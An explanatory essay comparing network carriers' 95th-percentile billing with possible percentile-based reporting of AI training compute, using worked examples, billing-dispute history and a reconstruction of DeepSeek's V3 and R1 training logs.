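# The 95th-Percentile Billing Method and the Reporting of AI Training Compute

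## Compute reports, samples and percentiles

Network carriers use 95th-percentile billing to charge business customers for internet traffic. The carrier measures a customer's traffic every five minutes, discards the highest 5 percent of the month's readings and charges for the highest reading left. A 30-day month has 8,640 readings, the number used in the worked example in *Optimal Response to Burstable Billing under Demand Uncertainty* (2016). The carrier discards 432 of them, so the customer can use the line's full capacity for a total of 36 hours without raising the bill.

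Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also use computing power, or compute, unevenly, and governments have begun to ask how much they use. A developer could report its compute the way a carrier bills traffic. It would sample the rate at which its chips work, drop the highest 5 percent of the samples and report the highest one left. This single number would reveal little about the business, and a faulty meter would hardly affect it. But it would also leave out the busiest 36 hours of a 30-day month, however hard the chips worked during them.

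The 95th-percentile rule is only a possible template for AI. As of December 2026, no law or published proposal appears to apply a percentile to AI compute; existing laws use a running total or the capacity of a computing cluster. The nearest published work is probably *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025). It recommends that developers count and itemise all the compute that goes into a project, which is close to the opposite of discarding the highest samples.

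### Totals and rates

"Compute" can mean either an amount of work or the speed of doing it. In the stricter sense, it is the total number of arithmetic operations that a job performs, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. A job's total compute is its average speed multiplied by its running time.

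Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a small example. The Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip running flat out for a week performs

3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 604,800 s ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

No real job runs flat out. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and the share of the theoretical peak that a job achieves is its utilisation. At a utilisation of 40 percent, the same chip would get through about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP in the week. For a whole cluster the sum has four factors:

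total compute = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation × seconds of use.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, use this product for audits of what cloud companies provide to their customers, and they point out that total compute and computing power measure different things. If the work divides evenly, 168 A100 chips finish in one hour what a single A100 does in a week, so the total compute is the same but the computing power is 168 times higher.

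Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, want both total compute and the rate of use because a customer could train a model partly with one cloud provider and partly with the next, staying below a reporting threshold at each. Neither provider would see a suspicious total, but both would see the customer using compute at the rate of a very large training run.

### Pretraining, post-training and inference

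The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes the usual stages at which a developer uses compute. In pretraining, the developer feeds a model enormous amounts of text, images or other data, from which it learns broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model with much less compute. The developer may train it further on selected examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Inference means running the finished model, for example to plan a trip. Newer "reasoning" models use more compute per question because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

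Cumulative training compute is all the compute a developer uses before deployment to make a model more capable. The boundary can be unclear. Developers often have one model write training material for another, so the first model's inference counts toward the second's training compute. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind, estimates that generating this material for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI calls that an extreme case.

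*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies report compute by use, with separate figures for pretraining, post-training, experiments, internal inference and service to customers. According to the paper, companies probably already track their compute closely to control costs, and the main difficulty is sorting it by use. Reporting a percentile of the whole fleet's rate of compute use would avoid the sorting, just as a carrier can meter traffic without knowing what it is for. However, the resulting figure would not distinguish a training run from a busy afternoon of customer queries.

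### Why governments ask for compute figures

Regulators want to know which models could cause large-scale harm, but they cannot measure that directly before a model exists, so they use training compute as a stand-in. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP.

Compute is an appealing measure largely because developers can estimate it before training starts, since a large run costs so much that they have to budget for it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, contrast this with test results, which come only after development, and effects on the public, which come only after release. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud company can check a compute figure without seeing the developer's code or data. They also note that compute rises with cost, so a threshold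 spares small firms. They estimate that, at 2024 prices, renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, stresses that large training runs are detectable because they need buildings full of equipment and a great deal of electricity.

Compute reports are useful mainly because training compute is related to what a model can do. According to Heim and Koessler, more training compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each of these relationships is loose, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

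More recent evidence supports the middle of the chain. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores from about 7,000 versions of language models on six tests. For each test they fitted a curve to the 98th percentile of scores, which only the top 2 percent of models with a given pretraining compute should exceed. They then checked whether curves fitted to older models held for newer ones. On four tests, the share of newer models above the curve was within about two percentage points of the expected 2 percent. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve, so the same pretraining compute produced more ability than before. Scores also varied widely among models with similar compute. The compute figure is thus a better guide to what a skilled developer can achieve than to how a particular model will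 perform.

Bommasani and colleagues, like Heim and Koessler, recommend using training compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer study, and basing further decisions on other evidence. Such a filter is meant to catch unusual cases, so a percentile rule that discards the most unusual readings needs a good justification.

### Four figures from one log

A developer could keep a log of the rate at which its chips work, and much of the data for it already exists. According to Heim and colleagues, cloud providers record which hardware a customer has and for how long, because they bill for it, and some also record how busy each chip is. But Ansari found that the compute rules of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check.

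Each entry in such a log is a sample, the average rate over one fixed interval. This averaging can hide short surges before anyone computes a percentile. If a cluster runs at 2 units for 59 minutes and at 9 units for one minute, the hourly sample is about 2.1.

Take a reporting window (the period that a report covers) of ten hours, with one sample per hour, in units of 10^18 FLOP/s:

2, 2, 3, 2, 9, 3, 2, 4, 3, 2

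The readings sum to 32. With 3,600 seconds in each hour, the total is 32 × 3,600 × 10^18, or about 1.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The mean rate is 3.2 and the maximum is 9. For the 90th percentile, drop the top tenth of the samples, here the single reading of 9, and take the highest one left, which is 4. (Many spreadsheets interpolate between neighbouring readings and would return 4.5, so a reporting rule would have to fix the convention.)

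The differences between the four figures show up when the log changes:

| Log | Total (FLOP) | Mean | Maximum | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.15 × 10^23 | 3.2 | 9 | 4 |
| The 9 becomes 90 | 4.07 × 10^23 | 11.3 | 90 | 4 |
| The 9 lasts two hours, replacing the 3 after it | 1.37 × 10^23 | 3.8 | 9 | 9 |
| A steady 3.2 all day | 1.15 × 10^23 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

A tenfold increase in the peak does not change the percentile, although it more than triples the total. One extra hour at the old peak more than doubles the percentile and adds less than a fifth to the total. The percentile is insensitive to how high use rises in the busiest tenth of the window, but it can change sharply when high use lasts longer than that tenth. The maximum has the opposite weakness, because a single bad reading can set it. The total and the mean give the same information once the length of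 the window is known, and neither distinguishes the steady day from the uneven one. None of the four measures depends on the order of the readings, so none shows when the use occurred.

### Four kinds of burst

"Burst" can mean several things, and a figure that reflects one kind may not reflect another. The simplest kind is a peak in the rate, like the 9 in the toy log, where the chips run much faster than usual for a while and then return to normal. A peak may be harmless, such as a stress test of new hardware. The maximum shows the peak, the total includes its operations, and the percentile excludes it if it is short enough.

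A developer could also fit a whole training run into a short time by using more chips. The run would appear in the log as a brief peak, even though it produced a new model. The A100 calculation illustrates the principle, although in practice chips lose time communicating with one another, so a hundred times as many chips would not finish quite a hundred times sooner. Finishing sooner does not change the total, but a percentile can miss the run altogether if it fits inside the discarded share of the window.

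Some important work never shows up as a peak in compute use. Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, usually takes around 1 percent of the pretraining compute, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Yet they cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, and o1, a reasoning model, scored 77 percent after extra training that probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. This comparison relies on Epoch AI's guess that o1 was built from GPT-4o, and part of the gain came from letting the model reason for longer at inference. Reasoning training may also not stay small, since Epoch AI estimated that its compute was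 growing about tenfold every three to five months.

A small stage at an ordinary or low rate can disappear from a compute report even when none of its samples are trimmed. It could be any of the hours at 2 in the toy log, and the 90th percentile would be 4 with or without it. The maximum would also stay the same, and the total would hardly change. Heim and Koessler treat the small size of fine-tuning as one reason to count only pretraining. That is convenient for a threshold, but it gives a regulator no sign of when a model's abilities jumped.

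The remaining kind is a short inference job, in which someone sets a finished model to a single hard task. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveys the main compute thresholds and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 FLOP in a model that makes many attempts or reasons at length. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that testers report capability as a function of the compute used at inference, because a score at one compute budget can understate what a model will do at a larger one. Such a job may not visibly change the rate on a fleet that serves customers around the clock, and cumulative training compute excludes it by definition.

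## How network carriers bill by the 95th percentile

### From byte counter to bill

A carrier's router keeps a running count of the bytes that pass in each direction through each customer's connection. Every five minutes the carrier reads each count, subtracts the previous reading and divides the difference by 300 seconds to get the average rate, which is one sample. If a count has risen by 37.5 gigabytes, the sample is 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s).

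Rubenstein (2001), who was disputing a provider's bill, described the remaining steps on the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG). At the end of the month, the carrier sorts and trims the samples, then multiplies the resulting percentile by a price per megabit per second. Replies described much the same procedure at AT&T and AboveNet. Cloudflare's *Bandwidth measurement*, a current documentation page for a service that filters out attack traffic, gives the same steps.

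In a 30-day month the carrier thus bills on the 433rd highest of 8,640 samples. A 31-day month has 8,928 samples, so the free allowance grows from 432 samples to 446, or about 37 hours. *Optimal Response to Burstable Billing under Demand Uncertainty* gives the rule as a formula. If x[t] is the sample for interval t, and τ is the number of samples in the month, then

P95 = min over ρ of ( max over t of ρ[t] · x[t] ),

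where each ρ[t] is either 0 or 1 and together they add up to 0.95τ, rounded up. A ρ[t] of 0 removes a sample and a ρ[t] of 1 keeps it. Of all the ways to keep 95 percent of the samples, the formula picks one that makes the largest kept sample as small as possible, which means removing the highest. The free samples can fall anywhere in the month, in one block or scattered, and the customer never has to say in advance which they will be.

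Many contracts also set a minimum. In an example from the carrier Astound (2023), a customer has committed to pay for 100 Mbit/s and its 95th percentile is 101 Mbit/s, so it pays for the extra 1 Mbit/s at a "burst rate" of $5. Under its current terms, Zenlayer, another carrier, also charges a committed fee plus an overage fee on any part of the monthly percentile above the commitment.

The carrier has to keep every sample until the month ends, because it cannot know before then which ones it will discard. In 2001, Greg Woods, who posted often in the thread that Rubenstein started, warned that two popular monitoring programs, MRTG and Cricket, were unsuitable for billing in their standard form because they averaged older samples together to save space. Woods also wanted the exact time of each reading recorded, so that an auditor could recompute the rates if some readings were missing.

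### Two directions, one bill

Rubenstein and his provider disagreed about how to combine inbound and outbound traffic. The provider added them together, while he expected to pay for the larger of the two. Several people on the list thought that other companies also added them.

*Volume-based Transit Pricing* (Raja, Dhamdhere and colleagues, 2014) describes two ways that carriers bill on the larger direction. Usually, the carrier computes a 95th percentile for each direction and bills the higher one. Less commonly, it takes the higher of the two rates in each five-minute interval and computes one 95th percentile from the resulting list. Suppose a customer normally runs at 1 Gbit/s both ways, but receives at 10 Gbit/s in 4 percent of the intervals and sends at 10 Gbit/s in a different 4 percent. Under the first method, each direction's peaks fall within the top 5 percent of intervals, which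 the percentile ignores, so the carrier bills 1 Gbit/s. Under the second, the peaks make up 8 percent of the combined list, so the carrier bills 10 Gbit/s.

The two methods rarely produce such different bills for real customers. Raja and colleagues applied both to every customer of SWITCH, the Swiss research and education network, over ten years. The median ratio between the results was close to 1, and the largest difference was a bill 20 percent higher under the second method. A similar choice would arise under a compute rule if a developer logged training and inference separately, because two separate percentiles would each exclude the top 5 percent of their own readings.

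### What one more sample costs

Take a customer who uses 1 Gbit/s all month, except for a single burst at 10 Gbit/s. The bill depends on whether the burst fits into the 432 free samples:

| Burst at 10 Gbit/s | Samples above 1 Gbit/s | Data moved in the month | Billed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 324 terabytes | 1 Gbit/s |
| 36 hours, starting as an interval starts | 432 | 470 terabytes | 1 Gbit/s |
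| 36 hours, starting halfway through an interval | 433 | 470 terabytes | 5.5 Gbit/s |
| 36 hours and 5 minutes, starting as an interval starts | 433 | 470 terabytes | 10 Gbit/s |

With the 36-hour burst, the customer moves 45 percent more data for the same price. Extending the burst by five minutes adds about a third of a terabyte and multiplies the bill by ten. At $5 per megabit per second, the price in Astound's example, the bill would rise from $5,000 to $50,000.

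In the third row, the customer sends the same burst but starts it two and a half minutes later. The burst now fills 431 intervals completely and two by half, and each half-filled interval averages 5.5 Gbit/s. The carrier discards the 431 full intervals and one half-filled interval, then bills on the other half-filled one. The bill also depends on how the billed sample is defined. The dissertation *Traffic Engineering in Planet-Scale Cloud Networks* (Singh, 2021) defines it as the 432nd highest of 8,640, not the 433rd, and under that definition even the perfectly timed 36-hour burst would cost ten times as much.

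Network operators know about this cliff. Hebert (2019) warned on the NANOG list that a customer who commits to 5 Gbit/s on a 10 Gbit/s line, then runs it at 10 for 1.6 days, pays for 10 that month. Hebert also said that missing data rarely matters, because if the carrier records lost readings as zeros, about a day and a half of them must go missing in a row before the result changes much. Missing data is more of a concern if someone can choose which readings to lose than if a meter fails at random. In the last row of the table, losing one five-minute reading from the burst would cut the bill by nine-tenths.

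### Why carriers ignore the highest samples

A carrier spends most of its money on capacity, and it has to build enough for the busiest times. Donelan (2001), also on the NANOG list, called the last 1 percent the most costly part of any network. Billing by total volume would not reflect this cost. In an example from David Schwartz, another participant, a customer who alternates between 0 and 45 Mbit/s moves as much data as one who runs steadily at 22.5 Mbit/s, but costs the carrier much more to support.

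The carrier has little need to bill on the maximum, because many customers share the network and their brief peaks seldom coincide. Suppose 100 customers each use 1 Gbit/s, and each jumps to 10 Gbit/s in a random 5 percent of the intervals. The network would need 1,000 Gbit/s to carry every peak at once. But more than 99 percent of the time, at most 12 customers peak together, and 208 Gbit/s is enough. If the carrier billed each customer on its own maximum, it would be charging them collectively for capacity it never builds.

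Trimming also protects customers from paying for traffic they did not ask for. David Maynard, who ran a hosting company, wrote in the same 2001 discussion that customers billed on actual usage worried about attacks in which outsiders flood a connection with junk. If an attack is short, its samples are discarded and do not raise the bill. Carriers like the method because it is cheap. As Raja and colleagues point out, it uses readings that carriers already collect for other purposes.

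The billing method assumes that a short peak does little harm. Woods almost said this in a reply to Donelan. When too much traffic arrives at once, packets wait or get lost, the software at each end slows down and sends them again, and the connection recovers. Woods contrasted this with an electricity grid, where excess demand "causes real damage". Donelan was more concerned than Woods about large customers. A few small customers gaming the billing are "just noise", but a single very large customer can force the carrier to build capacity, and it also has the most to gain from timing its traffic.

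Neither the sharing argument nor the argument that overload is mild transfers easily to AI. A regulator has no shared line to protect. It is concerned about the model or result that a burst of compute produces, and that harm is no smaller when other developers' chips are idle. There are also few frontier developers, so they resemble Donelan's handful of very large customers more than a hundred small ones. The method's protection against junk readings, such as those from a faulty meter, does carry over.

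### Do the bills match the costs?

Raja and colleagues tested the carriers' reasoning on real traffic. They used five-minute records from SWITCH for 2003 to 2012, covering about 50 universities and research sites. They added August 2013 data from three internet exchange points, where networks connect to swap traffic directly. The exchanges were Interlan and one each in Budapest and Slovakia, with 165 connected networks in total. The researchers recovered the exchange data by running text recognition on published graphs.

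They first divided each customer's 95th percentile by its average rate. A customer with a ratio of 3 pays for a rate three times its average. In the last four years of the SWITCH data, the mean ratio was between 2 and 3 for networks that mostly send data, such as content providers, and between 3.25 and 4 for networks that mostly receive it. The largest fifth of customers by volume had a mean ratio between 2.25 and 3, while the mean for the rest was always above 3. Ratios at the exchange points were lower but showed a similar gap, with 1.7 to 2.2 for senders and 2.6 to 2.8 for receivers. So two customers who move the same amount of data can pay different sums. The researchers suggest that the big senders may be smoothing their traffic on purpose, but the data are not enough to tell. Maynard's hosting customers had even steadier traffic, with an average around 70 percent of the 95th percentile,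 a ratio of about 1.4.

All of these ratios are above 1. In the worked example with the well-timed 36-hour burst, the ratio is 0.69, because the burst raises the average to 1.45 Gbit/s but leaves the 95th percentile at 1 Gbit/s. The percentile can only be below the average when the discarded samples contain much of the month's use. Anyone who received both figures could spot this, which is a reason never to report the percentile alone.

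Raja and colleagues then asked whether the customers with large bills were the ones whose traffic made the provider add capacity. They defined the provider's peak intervals as those in which its total traffic exceeded its own 95th percentile, and counted how many of each customer's peaks fell in them. In January 2012, 16 percent of SWITCH's customers had relatively small bills even though their peaks mostly coincided with the provider's. Another 15 percent had relatively large bills, although their peaks came mostly at other times. The results were similar at the exchange points.

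Economists have a standard way to divide a shared cost, the Shapley value. If the customers joined the network one at a time, each would raise the 95th percentile of the combined traffic by some amount. A customer's share is the average of that amount over every possible order of joining. With 50 customers there are about 10^64 orders, so in practice one has to estimate the shares from a random sample of orders. *Fair, Flexible and Feasible ISP Billing*, a follow-up paper by Raja, Shakkottai and colleagues, converted these shares back into percentiles and found that some customers should have paid on their 58th percentile and others on their 98th.

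As a cheaper substitute, the 2014 study proposed the provision ratio:

provision ratio = customer's average rate during the provider's peak intervals ÷ customer's own 95th percentile.

Suppose two customers both have a 95th percentile of 4 Gbit/s. One serves video in the evening and averages 3 Gbit/s during the provider's peak intervals, for a provision ratio of 0.75. The other copies backups at night and averages 0.4 Gbit/s during those intervals, for a ratio of 0.1. Under 95th-percentile billing, they pay the same. When the researchers compared customers in pairs, the provision ratio ranked them in the same order as the Shapley value in 76 to 82 percent of the pairs at SWITCH, and in 75 to 89 percent at the exchange points. The follow-up paper used the ratio to set a separate percentile for each customer, between the 92nd and the 98th, while keeping the provider's revenue at least as high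 as before.

The exact shares may not hold for commercial carriers, because SWITCH is an academic network and the exchange-point traffic was unpaid and only stood in for paid traffic. But any carrier needs to know when a customer's peaks occur to work out what they cost, and a percentile doesn't include that information.

### The dispute over five-minute averages

Rubenstein's question in 2001 started a second argument, about whether the 95th percentile measures anything stable. Geoff Huston, then at the Australian carrier Telstra, wrote in *What does 95th %tile mean?* (2001) that the reading had always struck him as "a randomly generated number". He gave the extreme case of a customer who runs a line at full speed for five minutes, leaves it idle for five, and repeats this all month. If the carrier's five-minute sampling intervals line up with the bursts, half the samples are at full speed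 and the 95th percentile is the full line rate. If the intervals shift by two and a half minutes, each one contains half a burst, so every sample is half the line rate, the 95th percentile is too, and the bill for the same traffic is halved.

Woods (2001) replied that the method was sound and auditable. Carriers read a counter every five minutes rather than taking a snapshot, so "every single byte is counted". Two meters at opposite ends of the line would agree if they used the same intervals and no data was lost between them. John Hawkinson, another participant, corrected Huston's first message, which had said the result could fall anywhere between zero and the full line rate. With byte counters, the result in this example can only fall between half the line rate and the full rate. Hawkinson also thought real traffic was very unlikely to line up so exactly with the meter's intervals.

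Woods was right that the counter misses nothing, but that does not answer Huston's objection, because the percentile still depends on how the carrier divides the month into intervals. Huston noted that a total does not have this weakness, since the same data give the same total provided both sides agree when the month starts and ends. A total for compute, in FLOP, would likewise be the same for samples of any length.

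Eight years later, in *On the 95-percentile billing method*, Dimitropoulos, Hurley and colleagues (2009) measured how much the interval matters by recomputing the percentile from a large set of traffic records with intervals of different lengths. Reasonable changes in length could raise the monthly bill of small and medium-sized websites by between 4.1 and 42.5 percent. For sites that averaged more than 10 Mbit/s, the percentile varied by less than 2.9 percent. Huston's worry therefore applies mainly to small customers, because large customers' traffic combines so many users that it is smoother.

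The percentile usually fell as the intervals got longer, because longer averages flatten the peaks, but sometimes it rose. A simple case shows how both can happen. Let a customer run at 1 Gbit/s and jump to 10 Gbit/s for one minute in every half hour:

- With one-minute samples, the jumps fill 3.3 percent of the list. The carrier discards them all, and the percentile is 1.
- With five-minute samples, one sample in six contains a jump. That is too many to discard, and the percentile is 2.8.
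- With half-hour samples, every sample contains a jump, diluted to 1.3.

Whoever sets the interval therefore has some control over the result. Donelan joked that an accountant could shift the intervals until the bill was as large as possible; a developer reporting its own compute would want to shift them to get the smallest figure. Woods's remedy was to sample more often. In *How to game the system* (2001), Woods calculated that a reading every five seconds would take less than 7 megabytes of storage per customer per month, which was already cheap. But sampling more often still leaves 5 percent of the month free.

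### What has changed since 2001

Carriers still bill by the 95th percentile, though Maynard expected them to phase it out as the industry matured. *Metrics for Assessing Changes in Flow-based Networks* (Rzepka and Chołda, 2025) describes five-minute samples and the 95th percentile as the industry standard for the connections that carriers sell to other networks. The paper repeats the criticisms from 2009 and 2014. No carrier appears to have adopted the provision ratio.

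Networks also use other arrangements. UUNET reports quoted by a customer in 2001 listed the 80th and 99th percentiles as well as the 95th, and "metered" customers got a count of their total bytes. Singh describes networks that exchange traffic for free and others that charge a flat fee per port. *Oceanus* (Lin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), a study by Alibaba Cloud and Chinese universities and research institutes, reports that large content networks today have a mixture of contracts. Some are based on average or maximum usage, but the 95th percentile predominates.

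In a newer refinement of the method, Cloudflare applies the percentile only to "clean" traffic, which is what remains after its filters have removed attacks. Attack traffic that the filters catch therefore doesn't raise the bill, however long the attack lasts. A compute rule could similarly let developers subtract documented hardware tests, which would weaken the case for discarding the highest samples without examining them.

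### How customers respond

Customers who pay by the 95th percentile have a reason to arrange their traffic around it. *Optimal Response to Burstable Billing under Demand Uncertainty* models a single customer, such as a company that rents space in a data centre. If the customer knows its demand in advance, the best plan is to serve demand in full during the busiest 5 percent of intervals, which are free, and cap use at one fixed level for the rest of the month. The paper also covers uncertain demand, and tests the method on Wikipedia page-view data. Compared with using bandwidth whenever demand arose, planning cut the bandwidth bill by 26 percent and raised the customer's surplus, meaning the value of the service minus its cost, by 23 percent.

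Customers with several connections can save much more, because each connection has its own free allowance. A company with twenty 10 Gbit/s lines, all billed separately, could send all its traffic over the first line for 36 hours, then over the second for 36 hours, and so on. Twenty turns would fill a 30-day month. The company would have moved 10 Gbit/s without a break, but the 95th percentile of every line would be zero. The percentiles of separate lines do not add up to the percentile of the combined traffic, which here is 10 Gbit/s. In practice, minimum commitments would stop the bill from reaching zero.

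Microsoft researchers built a less extreme version of this for a large cloud provider. *Cost-effective Cloud Edge Traffic Engineering with Cascara* (Singh, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) describes Cascara, software that decides every few minutes which outgoing link should carry which traffic. The provider often had several links that reached the same users about equally fast, so it could let traffic rise on one link while keeping it low on the others. On real traffic, Cascara saved between 11 and 50 percent of bandwidth costs at each of the provider's sites and added at most 3 milliseconds of delay.

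Singh's dissertation shows that, with perfect knowledge of the month's traffic and ignoring delay, the provider could have cut what it paid its three most expensive carriers by 65 percent on average. Part of this saving came from moving traffic to cheaper carriers. But when Singh set all three carriers' prices equal, the saving was still about 40 percent, so most of it came from how the carriers measured use. The provider also did not need control over all its traffic. In one month's data, it would have saved 37.5 percent if it could redirect half of the traffic on each link, and 28.6 percent if it could redirect 40 percent.

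Video companies do something similar. *Personalized Playback Technology* (2024) describes how a short-video platform can spread its downloads over several delivery companies and make their peaks fall at different times, because it is billed on the sum of their separate 95th percentiles. The paper recommends shifting the peaks between days rather than within a day, which is simpler and disturbs the network less.

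The strategy is risky because slightly exceeding the free allowance can raise the bill sharply. Lin and colleagues studied a content network with more than 2,300 sites, where demand is hard to predict and instructions take time to reach the machines. At one site, traffic ran higher than planned in 0.1 percent of the month's intervals, or about 45 minutes, and the billed rate rose from 10 percent of the site's capacity to 72 percent. When they replayed three months of the network's traffic, Cascara saved only 8.1 percent. Their own system, Oceanus, revises its plan during the month and saved 21.4 percent.

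Content networks have to deliver a video when someone wants to watch it, and much of the difficulty is predicting when that will be. An AI developer decides when a training run starts, how many chips it uses and often where it runs. If a reporting rule gave each data centre 36 free hours a month, the developer could plan around them with far less guesswork than a content network, and could pause a run that was about to exceed them.

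## A published training run measured by the carriers' rule

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published enough about two of its models to reconstruct a rough log of the chips it used. V3, released in December 2024, is a general-purpose language model. R1, released a month later, is a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from V3's pretrained version, mainly by reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek gives its figures in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour. It trained both V3 and R1 on Nvidia H800 chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2,788,000 GPU-hours for V3, on a cluster of 2,048 chips. The Nature paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), refers readers to a supplement for the cost. The longer version, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes that supplement and gives a total of 147,000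 GPU-hours, mostly on 512 chips. About two-thirds of that went into R1-Zero, a first version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone.

### From GPU-hours to a log

Dividing the GPU-hours by the number of chips gives the length of each stage:

| Stage | Chips | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,048 | 1,301 | 2,664,000 |
| V3 extension to longer texts | 2,048 | 58 | 119,000 |
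| V3 post-training | 2,048 | 2 | 5,000 |
| R1-Zero | 512 | 198 | 101,000 |
| Making training examples for R1 | 512 | 10 | 5,000 |
| R1 | 512 | 80 | 41,000 |

DeepSeek did not publish chip counts for V3's two short stages or for making the examples, so the table uses the count from the neighbouring stages. It also shows the stages as running back to back, although the real order was more complicated because DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to help with V3's post-training.

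A five-minute meter would have taken about 19,800 samples over these 69 days. The top 5 percent is 990 samples, or about 82 hours, all at 2,048 chips. The next highest sample is also at 2,048, so that is the 95th percentile (P95). Changing the log gives these results:

| Log | GPU-hours | Days | Mean chips | Maximum | P95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 alone | 2,788,000 | 57 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
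| V3, then R1 | 2,935,000 | 69 | 1,780 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| V3 with pretraining twice as long, then R1 | 5,599,000 | 123 | 1,898 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| R1 alone | 147,000 | 12 | 512 | 512 | 512 |

Pretraining keeps the whole cluster busy for weeks, so there is no peak to trim. The rule discards more than three days of readings, but the result is still the size of the cluster, which is also the maximum.

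The published figures probably make the run look steadier than it was. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) and reports 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion. Multiplying the two gives exactly the 2,664,000 GPU-hours reported for pretraining. DeepSeek may therefore have multiplied a typical speed by the amount of data, which would leave out any stoppages. It does report that it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model.

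### The same figure for a run of any length

If DeepSeek had pretrained V3 for twice as long, it would have used nearly twice as many GPU-hours and reported the same P95. P95 therefore can't show when a run passes a threshold on total compute. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, by multiplying six operations per parameter per token by the 37 billion parameters that the model uses for each token and the 14.8 trillion training tokens. At that pace, the same cluster would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 165 days, and P95 would be 2,048 chips both before and after.

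A series of monthly reports would show roughly how many months the run lasted, but each month's figure could still fit very different amounts of compute. To report 2,048 chips for a 30-day month, a developer needs at least 433 samples at that level, or about 74,000 GPU-hours. It would report the same number if it kept those chips busy all month, which would use nearly 1.5 million GPU-hours, about twenty times as many.

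The total and P95 are more useful together. Dividing V3's total of 2,788,000 GPU-hours by its P95 of 2,048 chips gives 1,361 hours, the correct length of the run, but only because the number of chips in the log is constant.

### The reasoning stage

R1's training accounts for 5 percent of the combined GPU-hours and 17 percent of the samples. None of those samples is high enough for the rule to discard, and P95 would be the same without them. Adding R1 to the log lowers the mean because it adds 12 days of lighter use.

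Yet this stage produced the reasoning ability. During R1-Zero's training, its average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Guo and colleagues also note that if users get around R1's safeguards, its better reasoning can make a dangerous plan more workable. A regulator would want to know about such an improvement in reasoning.

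The result is partly due to V3, since reinforcement learning works much better on a strong base model. Epoch AI says most of the difficulty is in having such a model. P95 records the scale of the work on V3, but it does not show that DeepSeek then did something new with the model.

Counting operations instead of chips makes the reasoning stage look smaller still. In January 2025, before DeepSeek published R1's GPU-hours, Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. That now looks far too high. Using Epoch AI's figure for the H800's peak rate, 512 chips could perform only about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP in 198 hours, even at full speed. Epoch AI had assumed 65,536 answers per training step, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, and had warned that this was its biggest uncertainty. DeepSeek later reported 512 answers per step, over 10,400 steps.

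With those numbers, and with Epoch AI's other assumptions of 4,000 tokens per answer and 8 operations per parameter and token, the estimate falls to

10,400 × 512 × 4,000 × 37 × 10^9 × 8 ≈ 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

The answers grew longer during training, so the true figure may be two or three times higher. It would still be below 1 percent of V3's pretraining compute, and the chips would have run at only a few percent of their peak rate.

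Waiting for the longest answers probably explains much of this. R1-Zero generated 8,192 answers at a time and learned from them in 16 steps, so each batch took 18 minutes on average. One answer at the initial limit of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes at 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers. DeepSeek later doubled the limit.

The reasoning stage would also be hard to notice in a total, because it would add only about 5 percent to the GPU-hours and less than 1 percent to the FLOP. But the total would at least include the stage, and a regulator who also asked for a breakdown could find it.

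### What else the cluster was doing

R1 would have been more visible in a monthly report if it had been the only job that month. Its 12 days fill 40 percent of a 30-day month, so P95 would have been 512 chips, which would have looked like a lull after two months at 2,048. If the cluster had also spent 37 hours of that month on another job using all 2,048 chips, P95 would have returned to 2,048.

Running R1 on extra chips beside a 2,048-chip job would have had the opposite effect. The combined use would have been 2,560 chips for 12 days, and P95 would have risen by a quarter. The regulator would have seen that the developer was using more chips, but would not have known the reason.

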